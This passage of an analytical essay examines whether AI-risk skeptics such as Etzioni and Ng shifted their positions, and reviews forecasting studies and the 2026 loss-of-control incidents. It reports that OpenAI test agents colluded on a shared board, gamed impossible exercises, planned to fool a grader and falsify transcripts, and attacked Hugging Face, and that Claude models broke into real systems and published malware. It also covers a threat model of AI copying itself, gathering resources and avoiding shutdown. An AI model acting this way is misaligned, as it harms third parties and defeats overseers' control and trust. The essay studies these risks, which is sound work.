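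It is also the canary that matters most to Etzioni's older argument. In 2014 he dismissed the idea of AI with its own purposes by comparing it to a calculator that makes its own calculations. An AI that decides for itself what to learn would be close to that calculator, and if it appeared, he would have to reconsider his doubt about risk as well as his doubt about timing. A perfect self-driving car would give him no reason to reconsider his doubt about risk, since it still goes where the passenger tells it to.

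### What Etzioni said in 2026

By October 2026, one of the warning signs Etzioni called canaries had been present for more than three years. In *Murphy's Law of AI* (2026), an August 7 column for the Seattle technology site GeekWire, he wrote about the danger of AI systems that exceed their limits. He called that summer's AI break-ins entirely predictable, and argued that better alignment would not prevent the next one and that people should restrict what an agent can access.

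Two months later Etzioni debated the MIT professor Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* he had cited in 2020 as an example of the fear he was answering. The New York Post filmed the debate, and Etzioni (2026) wrote about it in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*. Neither man expected AI companies to regulate themselves successfully, and both wanted to give an AI system no more access than it needs. They disagreed about whether to blame OpenAI's sandbox breakout that summer on rogue AI or human error. AI companies had divided similarly over their own incidents. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive blamed rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error.

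GeekWire's summaries of the two columns don't mention the canaries, but they show Etzioni recommending something like what he had said should happen if a canary died. A limit on what an agent can touch is a kind of red line, and someone who thinks companies can't regulate themselves presumably wants somebody else to enforce the limit.

This makes it hard to show that he moved the goalposts. He stated a condition beforehand, and events met it, so the first two parts of the charge hold. The third is doubtful. In 2020 he thought concern about superintelligence was a distraction until a canary died, and in 2026 he was publicly arguing for safeguards against AI systems breaking into places they shouldn't. He may still think that superintelligence is a long way off and that Tegmark is far too alarmed. But he had promised only that there would be a time for off-switches and red lines, and he is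 now asking for similar things.

Etzioni told readers to watch for his canaries, so he should still say which of them he thinks have happened. Perhaps he now believes that conversation was a poor canary because language models learned to talk without gaining the versatility he expected. That would be a respectable reason, similar to the one Yudkowsky gave for discounting Deep Blue. It would also be a concession, since Etzioni had described the canaries as marking "inflection points" for the whole field.

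Etzioni's promise of ample time has held up worse than his canaries. If the break-ins of 2026 were as predictable as he says, people had time to prevent them and did not use it well. Kokotajlo's objection in 2020 was mainly about how long the work would take. Etzioni's own complaint about self-regulation suggests that companies may not do the work even when they have time.

### Ng's two reasons

Ng's remark about Mars is usually treated as a doubt about timing, and Etzioni read it that way in the Stanford interview, calling the concern "just too early" and "too hypothetical". Ng did talk about timing in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub (2015) shared on February 27. He said that in hundreds of years, when people had colonized Mars, overpopulation there might be a pressing problem, with people dying of pollution, but that it wasn't productive to work on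 it now. Likewise, he said, some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

Another reason Ng gave in the same interview was that he could not see "any path for the software we write to turn evil". Computers were becoming more intelligent, he said, but most of the people he talked to did not think this was leading to sentience or consciousness. When the interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, he talked about human-level AI instead and said it would need significantly different algorithms. He noted that translation programs had been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people did.

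Ng repeated both reasons for years. In December 2015, he changed his comparison from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). Fortune (2016) reports that in March 2016 he told an audience that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He didn't object to committees studying the question, but he didn't want to sit on one. A year later, he said in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he saw no clear path to sentient AI and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it came at all. *Stanford's Robot Makers*, from Stanford News, reports that he gave the same range for general intelligence.

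Ng gave the two reasons a paragraph apart in a Quora answer, reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He wrote of Mars, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!", and then said he saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity. He thought fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to spend resources on a phantom.

So Ng already doubted that AI could be dangerous before his timing began to look bad. But in 2015 his doubt was mostly about the programs of the time. He said there was no realistic path "from the stuff we work on today", which leaves open what might come from the different algorithms he thought human-level AI would require. His point about sentience was more general but weaker. As Russell's argument about switched-off machines shows, an AI could resist people to reach its goal, whether or not it felt anything.

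### Ng asks how it could happen

In April 2023 the blogger Montgomery accused Ng of reversing himself. In *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), Montgomery recalled the 2015 remark and marveled at how much seven years of AI research had changed. But in June Ng gave his newsletter readers no sign that he had come to fear for humanity. His letter, *Existential Risk?* (2023), responded to the statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio had signed the week before. "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction," Ng wrote. He listed risks he did accept, including bias, lost jobs and the concentration of power. He also said that because he respected some of the people who disagreed, he had an ethical responsibility to make sure he understood them, and that he would talk to them and report back.

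In the letter, Ng does not say that human-level AI is hundreds of years away, or even far away, though his Mars comparison had depended on that. His argument now rests entirely on his other original doubt, about how AI could cause an extinction, and that doubt is broader than before. In 2015 he could imagine that some AI might turn evil in the distant future, but in 2023 he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

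He had stated his doubt about mechanism by February 2015, early enough to fall back on it later. In its early form, the doubt concerned the software that he and his colleagues were then writing, so he needed a new argument to support a claim about all future AI.

Ng reported back, as he had promised, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween letter that same year. He wrote that the people he had consulted worried mainly that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI might inadvertently wipe out humanity, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to saying that "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove it wouldn't, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us.

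Ng asked the other side, which is more than most skeptics did, and he is right that a bare possibility is a weak argument. But the comparison with other species is less vague than he makes it sound. Humans have driven animals to extinction many times without hating them, usually because they wanted the land or the meat. This answers his old objection that software has no path to turning evil, since humans didn't have to turn evil to do it. He could have argued, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that people will keep enough control to prevent something similar, but in the letter he objects only to the lack of detail. His comparison with radio waves is also weak, because companies are spending billions of dollars to make AI more capable, and nobody is making a similar effort to attract aliens with radio waves.

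Much of the letter is about the harm that fear does. Ng reported that high school students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company in which his AI Fund had invested, were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause extinction. He believed many worried people were sincere, but others had money to gain: speakers from fees, nonprofits from donations, and large companies from licensing rules that would hold back free competitors. As an investor in AI, Ng also had something to gain if people feared it less, but neither his interests nor theirs show how dangerous AI is.

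Three years of AI progress did not change Ng's conclusion. In September 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also saw the warnings as a wave of public relations meant to shape regulation. He had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023.

Ng's remark that "We haven't even landed on the planet yet" suggests that a landing would matter, but he did not say what achievement in AI would count as one, so the charge of moving the goalposts fails against him. Like anyone whose doubt is about timing, he still has a weaker obligation to give the danger some attention as capable AI comes closer. He met it in 2023 by asking people to explain the risk, even if he dismissed their answers too quickly.

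On the graded view, someone who expected general intelligence in hundreds or thousands of years, and now expects it much sooner, should think a catastrophe this century at least somewhat more likely, unless they have learned something reassuring about how AI behaves. But Ng has given no probability for catastrophe if such AI arrives. If his has always been close to zero, like Fay's, the change in the risk he sees this century could be too small to matter, and his calm in 2026 would be consistent with what he said in 2015.

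Etzioni and Ng both faced the problem that nobody can prove a disaster won't happen. Etzioni named events that would make him take the danger more seriously, and critics can now check and dispute those events. Ng complained in 2023 that he was being asked to prove a negative, but he still hasn't said what events would change his mind.

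## What forecasters and researchers believed about capability and about risk

The opinions of two public figures, Etzioni and Ng, can't show how often doubt about AI's abilities goes together with doubt about its danger. Forecasting researchers have collected estimates from hundreds of other people, asking many of them both how fast AI would improve and how likely it was to end humanity. The two doubts were linked in their answers, but too loosely to be a single attitude, and much of the link came from doubt about timing. If they were a single attitude, the people who expected AI to fail its tests would also be the ones who thought it harmless, and every test it passed would discredit both beliefs.

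### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, generalists who had proven accurate on short-term questions. The tournament covered 172 questions in four stages and rewarded both accurate predictions and persuasive arguments.

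Experts and superforecasters were especially far apart on AI. The experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

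By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and those on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts 24.6 percent.

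So the group that doubted AI's abilities more also doubted its danger more. A superforecaster who had given the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance and extinction a 0.38 percent chance could, after the result, consistently multiply the extinction estimate by as much as 43, to about 16 percent. An increase that large would make sense only if they had thought extinction impossible unless AI won gold that early. Hardly anybody thinks that, so the right increase is much smaller, but it would still be odd for a forecaster who was so surprised to make no change at all.

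The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the superforecasters were again closer. A habit of expecting slow change would explain why superforecasters did better than experts on green technology and worse on AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

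The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about existential risk and found no significant correlation. Participants' track records therefore don't help settle the argument about risk. But the accuracy scores cover climate, weapons and energy as well as AI, so a participant could score well by being right about hydrogen and wrong about the Olympiad. Accuracy about AI in particular could still be linked to fear of it.

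Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters were still underestimating AI progress. They and the general public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This weakens superforecasters' low estimates of the danger, at least to the extent that those estimates assume slow progress.

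### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

Some readers of the tournament's results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's case fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in discussion with eleven people who were worried about AI. The organizers found the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through a wider search for safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

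The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The skeptics read a long series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent in which they summarized each other's views. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side stated them.

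The skeptics and the worried group still disagreed at the end. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Because the organizers had picked people who strongly disagreed, the gap doesn't indicate how common either view is. But it does show that intelligent people can have the arguments explained to them clearly for two months and still disagree.

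The worried group's estimates fell just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when AI had become visibly more capable. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had begun to respond, and one of these three went from 60 percent to 30. Like the imaginary Gus, these three became less worried despite rapid progress, and they gave their reasons. A critic who treats every fall in someone's estimate during a year of breakthroughs as evasion would have to accuse them of it too.

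### What a famous proof would have changed

Participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organizers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers used these answers and each participant's overall risk estimate to calculate the risk if the event did not happen. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at 20 percent, the chance of the event at 35 percent, and the risk if it happens at 28 percent must put the risk at about 15.7 percent if it doesn't, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20.

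The table shows the median answers to five questions about what AI would be able to do. The risk is of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance of it | Skeptics' risk if yes / if no | Worried group's chance of it | Worried group's risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a few famous problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.75% |
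| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 65% | 25% / 16% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 33% | 26% / 21% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% | 10% | 30% / 20.7% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |

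The famous problems were the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis was on both lists. A solution counted only if prompts to an AI had identified its key pieces. Alpöge's proof with Claude seems to qualify, though a panel at Open Philanthropy was to make the final decision.

The skeptics thought such a solution twice as likely as the worried group did. They also said, more than three years beforehand, that it would change their view of the risk only slightly. The median skeptic's estimate would be 0.12 percent with a solution and 0.10 percent without one. A participant with those views who read about the Riemann proof in November 2026 and stayed calm was being consistent with that forecast.

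Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named as a warning sign, but the worried group mostly didn't treat a solution as one either, even though its few members were chosen for their fear of AI. The group's median estimate was lower with a solution than without one. The two medians may belong to different people, so this doesn't mean that anyone would have found the proof reassuring.

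Participants gave these answers after ten minutes' thought, and people do not always know how they will react. Worried participants often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of new political attention. Participants also answered one question twice, about two AI disasters of increasing size. After ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37 percent. After about an hour on a slightly clarified version, it was 17 percent. A skeptic's advance statement about the Riemann hypothesis is therefore good evidence of honesty but weaker evidence of careful thought.

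AI may soon reach another threshold, in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported in September that the best models were approaching superforecasters' accuracy. If they beat a team of ten superforecasters by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate should double to 0.2 percent. That would be a real change, but the estimate would still be small, as with Ed's sixfold rise to 1.2 percent.

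Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by their value of information, which combines how far an answer would move someone's estimate with how likely that answer is. A question therefore scores low if only a very unlikely answer would move the estimate much. Among the questions due by 2030, the highest-scoring one for each group was whether its own allies would change their estimates. If the median superforecaster from the tournament came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1 percent. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, and the median skeptic's would not change.

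Superforecasters who wait for their peers to worry about AI resemble the students in Latané and Darley's smoky room experiment, who sat still because the others were sitting still. It can be sensible to treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to worry, someone has to start worrying without waiting for the others.

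### The best shared crux

For pairs made up of one skeptic and one worried participant, the question most likely to reduce disagreement was whether evaluators would find that AI could survive and spread on its own. The organizers named ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, but a similar project would also count. By December 31, 2030, the evaluator would have to conclude that the most advanced models could do three things:

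1. **Replicate.** They can make detailed, workable plans for duplicating themselves without direct human intervention.
2. **Acquire resources.** They can independently obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need to run and replicate.
3. **Avoid deactivation.** Once they are running outside a controlled setting, they can keep going even if people try to switch them off.

The models would have to show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. The evaluator would decide what counts as effective, and a panel would settle disagreements between evaluators.

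Two people could read the same evaluation and disagree about whether the third requirement was met, because resisting shutdown could mean different things. It might mean that an AI can rent computers from several companies, so that other copies keep running when one company deletes the copies it hosts. Or it might mean that an AI can break into secure data centers and stay there while people hunt for it, which is far harder.

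The question remains open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator reaches the full conclusion sooner. A break-in like those of summer 2026 could make a positive answer more likely, but it wouldn't settle the question, because an AI can get out of a test environment without being able to pay for its own computers or survive an attempt to switch it off.

Even this question was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a skeptic at 0.2 percent and a worried participant at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the evaluators said yes, the skeptic would barely move and the worried participant would rise to 30.5 percent, leaving them about 30 points apart. If the evaluators said no, the worried participant would fall to 19.4 percent, and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Combining the pair's views gives a 22 percent chance of yes,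 which makes the expected gap about 21.5 points.

So if AI passed this threshold, these two people would disagree more. Learning the answer would bring them closer on average only because the answer is more likely to be no, and several years without the dangerous abilities would reassure the worried participant. This is a reason to doubt that a dramatic demonstration would unite the two camps.

A yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, a much stronger response than that of the skeptic in that pair. One of the skeptics said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". This is a proper condition for concern because it has a date, written criteria and a stated response. If evaluators announce a yes in 2028 and a participant who promised that tenfold increase stays at 0.1 percent without explaining why, the charge of moving the goalposts will be fair. But outsiders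 won't be able to direct it at anyone in particular, because the participants are anonymous.

Some participants gave reasons for reacting less strongly to the discovery. One skeptic said that an AI might only barely have all three abilities, that it might not use them to hurt anyone, and that the discovery would probably prompt more work on safety. A few worried participants said they would feel better, because the discovery would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem in time.

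An evaluation alone would not make most of these skeptics expect disaster. They also considered a case in which AI caused a catastrophe that killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, and then, within three years, another at least ten times as large. The median skeptic would then put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3 percent, thirteen times the original figure. The skeptics would therefore change their estimates in response to evidence, though critics may reasonably question whether they would change them enough.

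### Why the two groups disagreed about the long run

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the worried group 88 percent. By that measure, the skeptics doubted AI's abilities no more than the worried group did, so their much lower estimates of risk must have come from doubt that such capable AI would be dangerous.

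The two groups, however, gave very different answers about what would happen after AI reached that level. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median skeptic said 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics said never. Some skeptics thought the remaining few percent of tasks would be important and hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars, or that robots would lag behind software. The skeptics also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent in the worried group.

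Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the long-run disagreement:

- how long it will take AI to go far beyond humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The first of these is a doubt about capability, but at a much higher level than any Olympiad tests. The other three are doubts about risk. The skeptics argued that only a small share of an AI's possible goals would require getting rid of people, that people live in too many remote places for an AI to kill them all easily, and that humans would fight back once the danger became obvious. None of the 2026 mathematics results bears much on those three arguments.

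Both groups also argued that an outcome must be improbable because it required a long chain of events. Skeptics said this about extinction, and worried participants said it about survival. Multiplying probabilities can't settle which outcome to treat as the default. The skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

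The disagreement nearly disappeared when participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes within a thousand years. These outcomes included human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
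| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The rows are separate medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100. The figures still show that much of the skeptics' lower concern about this century came from doubt about timing. The skeptics gave bad outcomes from AI a probability close to the worried group's, but placed most of it after 2100.

This makes AI's recent progress count more against them than the question about famous mathematics problems suggests. Suppose a skeptic who expected the takeover of human decisions in 2450 now expects it in 2070. Some of the danger they had placed in later centuries should then move into this one, unless they had counted on those centuries to make AI safer, in which case they have lost that protection. Their estimate of the chance of extinction might rise much less, because people would survive many of these outcomes. The Riemann proof doesn't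 by itself justify moving the date by 380 years, but someone who has given a date that far away can't treat rapid progress as irrelevant.

### When expected dates change and the risk doesn't

The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers in 2022 put a 50 percent chance on this happening by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date had moved up to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5 percent. At first, this seems to show that researchers failed to update their views on risk.

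The 5 percent is a conditional risk, because the question about outcomes told researchers to assume that such machines would exist at some point. It is the second factor in the formula that separated Ann from Bob. An earlier date doesn't have to change it, though the chance of a catastrophe by a given year should rise, as Ed's did. The 5 percent therefore doesn't prove that nothing makes researchers worry, though a critic could read it that way.

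The flat 5 percent also fits less flattering explanations. Having less time to prepare should have made some researchers more worried, and many may have given a convenient round number both times. The median can also stay the same while many individual estimates change. If five researchers go from 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent to 1, 4, 5, 20 and 40, three have doubled their estimates and the median is still 5. Because the two surveys did not follow a fixed group of people, they can't show which researchers changed their minds or whether any particular researcher had good reasons not to.

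The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Because the panel questions the same people repeatedly, it can show whether those who come to expect AI capabilities sooner also raise their estimates of the danger. The results still depend on careful wording. The institute had to correct its first report because it had presented panelists' guesses about how other panelists would answer as direct estimates of what would happen.

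The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In 2022, superforecasters had expected AI to win Olympiad gold five years later than experts did. The milestones are too different to compare directly, but the 2026 answers don't support the idea that superforecasters always expect slower progress than experts.

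The panel's next round, in May and June, was about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. But the experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These answers are consistent with expecting serious damage from AI, wanting precautions against it, and still thinking a catastrophe unlikely, a position that the usual argument between skeptics and doomers overlooks.

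Many of that round's questions asked forecasters to assume a particular speed of AI progress and then estimate the harm, which comes close to measuring the two doubts separately. A forecaster who gives nearly the same low risk for slow and rapid progress is calm for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities, and can stay calm after a breakthrough without being inconsistent. If the estimate is much higher for rapid progress, the forecaster has implied in advance that a breakthrough should raise concern. The forecasters gave all of these answers before that autumn's mathematics results, so the answers show what they were committed to but not yet whether they kept to it.

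## How skeptics read the loss-of-control incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed loss-of-control incidents, in which AI systems acted outside the limits their operators had set. People such as LeCun, who had not been worried about how powerful AI would behave, now had to explain these incidents.

An Olympiad medal is a threshold of skill because it shows what an AI can do. A threshold of conduct is an event that shows what an AI does with its skill when its instructions run out or get in its way. In the formula that separated Ann from Bob, evidence of skill mainly affects the chance that highly capable AI will exist, while evidence of conduct mainly affects the conditional risk, which is the risk if such AI does exist. The two overlap, since an agent too weak to break into a company can't show whether it would. But Fay always expected capable AI and thought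 it would be safe, so she could read about the Riemann proof and leave her estimates almost unchanged, whereas a break-in bears directly on her low estimate of the conditional risk.

### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, programs in which a language model chooses one action after another, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began sharing a message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

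The trouble began mostly with agents that had been given impossible exercises because of an oversight by the test's designers. The agents soon learned how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they worked together on ways to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked, and less to steal answers.

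More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack took part in it. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Some volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own runs. At least a fifth showed an interest in falsifying their transcripts, though in the cases METR saw, they meant to fool the automatic grader, not people. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behavior or whether the agents would have done something worse.

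80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the attack required an emergency response from Hugging Face's security team but caused no major harm to the company's systems or customers. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until July 19, eight days after the attack began. By then, other agents were already hacking OpenAI.

Anthropic's four cases were smaller. In each, a Claude model working alone broke into real outside systems during a hacking exercise. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it some access. In July Anthropic treated the cases it had found by then as something close to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September the company withdrew that explanation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of the episode with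 stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic now blames the models' biased reasoning (a tendency to read the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm in order to finish). It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. It also regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. That is a reason to be a little less certain of METR's account of motive too, since it relies heavily on what the agents wrote to themselves.

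### The case that alignment failed

Scott Alexander made this case in July in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten. He began with the mitigating facts: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, and it may have botched the test environment. He then answered the defense that the AI was only doing what OpenAI had told it to do, arguing that misalignment was always going to look like that. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI ordered to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips.

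Many people had stopped taking the paperclip story seriously because language models seemed to imitate people rather than pursue goals. *AI 2027* predicted that models would start to pursue goals, because companies would want agents that could finish long tasks, and training that rewards success would give those agents goals built around success. METR's account of agents breaking into a company to improve their scores fits that prediction very well.

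Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned people worried about AI not to overclaim. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the attack could not show that such training fails (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*). Anthropic's cases are better evidence on this point because they involved production models that the company had tried to train to behave well.

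Alexander also criticized the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thought was taking comfort in how little harm the attack had done. He compared this to a cancer patient feeling reassured because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison works if AI break-ins get worse with time. Alexander expects them to because AI keeps getting better at hacking, which is a good reason. The incidents are weaker grounds for expecting extinction. They support MIRI's claim that training can give AI the wrong goals, but an agent trying to get a passing grade is very little evidence about whether humanity would lose a fight with a superintelligence.

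The evidence is mixed for LeCun and Zador's 2019 argument that AI has no survival instinct. Agents that ruined their own runs for the sake of the group don't seem to have one. But they took access that nobody had given them because it helped with their goal, as Russell's argument would lead us to expect.

### Narayanan and Kapoor between the two camps

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, tried to find a position between AI safety researchers and security practitioners. The researchers mostly saw an alignment crisis that will deepen as agents learn to reason covertly, while the practitioners mostly saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. In McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, for instance, a security specialist at Sophos argued that fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome.

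Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI protected itself poorly and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they do not believe that 30-year-old methods will be enough for more capable agents, and they call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem.

They want more investment in three areas:

- research into better ways of controlling agents as they become more capable
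- work that turns known control techniques into tools companies can use
- changes inside companies, so that people actually use those tools

They also want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they would use standards for how the companies are run to pace the development of the best models. They expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment. They don't accept that a rogue agent is a catastrophe in itself. They would build defenses against specific dangers, starting with cyberattacks, which agents can now carry out on their own, and including biological weapons and military AI.

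Most of this was in print before July 2026. Narayanan had told Cotra in April 2025 to assume that any model can escape, so an escape would not have shocked him. But they now think control is harder. In an essay published that month by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that control required no technical breakthroughs. Now they say that people will be able to control more capable agents only with adequate investment, including in new research. This position is much less reassuring, though it doesn't flatly contradict the earlier one, since research can succeed without a breakthrough.

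They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities from one field to another, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. The admission about precautions is central to their case, because methods of control protect people only if companies use them.

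Narayanan and Kapoor count one prediction as a success, their continuity hypothesis that dangerous behavior will become visible while AI is still too weak to do serious harm. The agents in the July incidents were bad at covering their tracks, did little damage, and provoked a fierce public reaction. Cotra, who had pressed Narayanan on this assumption in 2025, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same transcripts. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

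The weak point in the hypothesis is the word "visible". Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies have since locked down their systems but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor would have great trouble explaining a case in which agents ran undetected inside a company for months and the public learned of it only through a disaster. They do not name such a case, but this difficulty follows from what they say.

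In 2025, Narayanan had named a related condition for changing his position, a shift in cybersecurity that favored attackers. This is the condition closest to these incidents. In September 2026, he and Kapoor thought such a shift was plausible but not certain, and they wanted urgent action anyway. They had therefore moved in the direction he promised before they were sure the condition had been met.

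The Narayanan and Kapoor guide of 2025 described their worldview as "almost tautological", which would be a flaw in a theory meant to be tested against evidence. The list of mistakes shows that parts of the worldview can be proved wrong. The part about adequate investment is harder to test, because if agents defeat good controls in 2027, somebody can always say that the investment was too small. Narayanan and Kapoor could make this part easier to test by saying what level of precaution they expect to be enough, and against what kind of agent.

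### Newport and the dog with the weedwhacker

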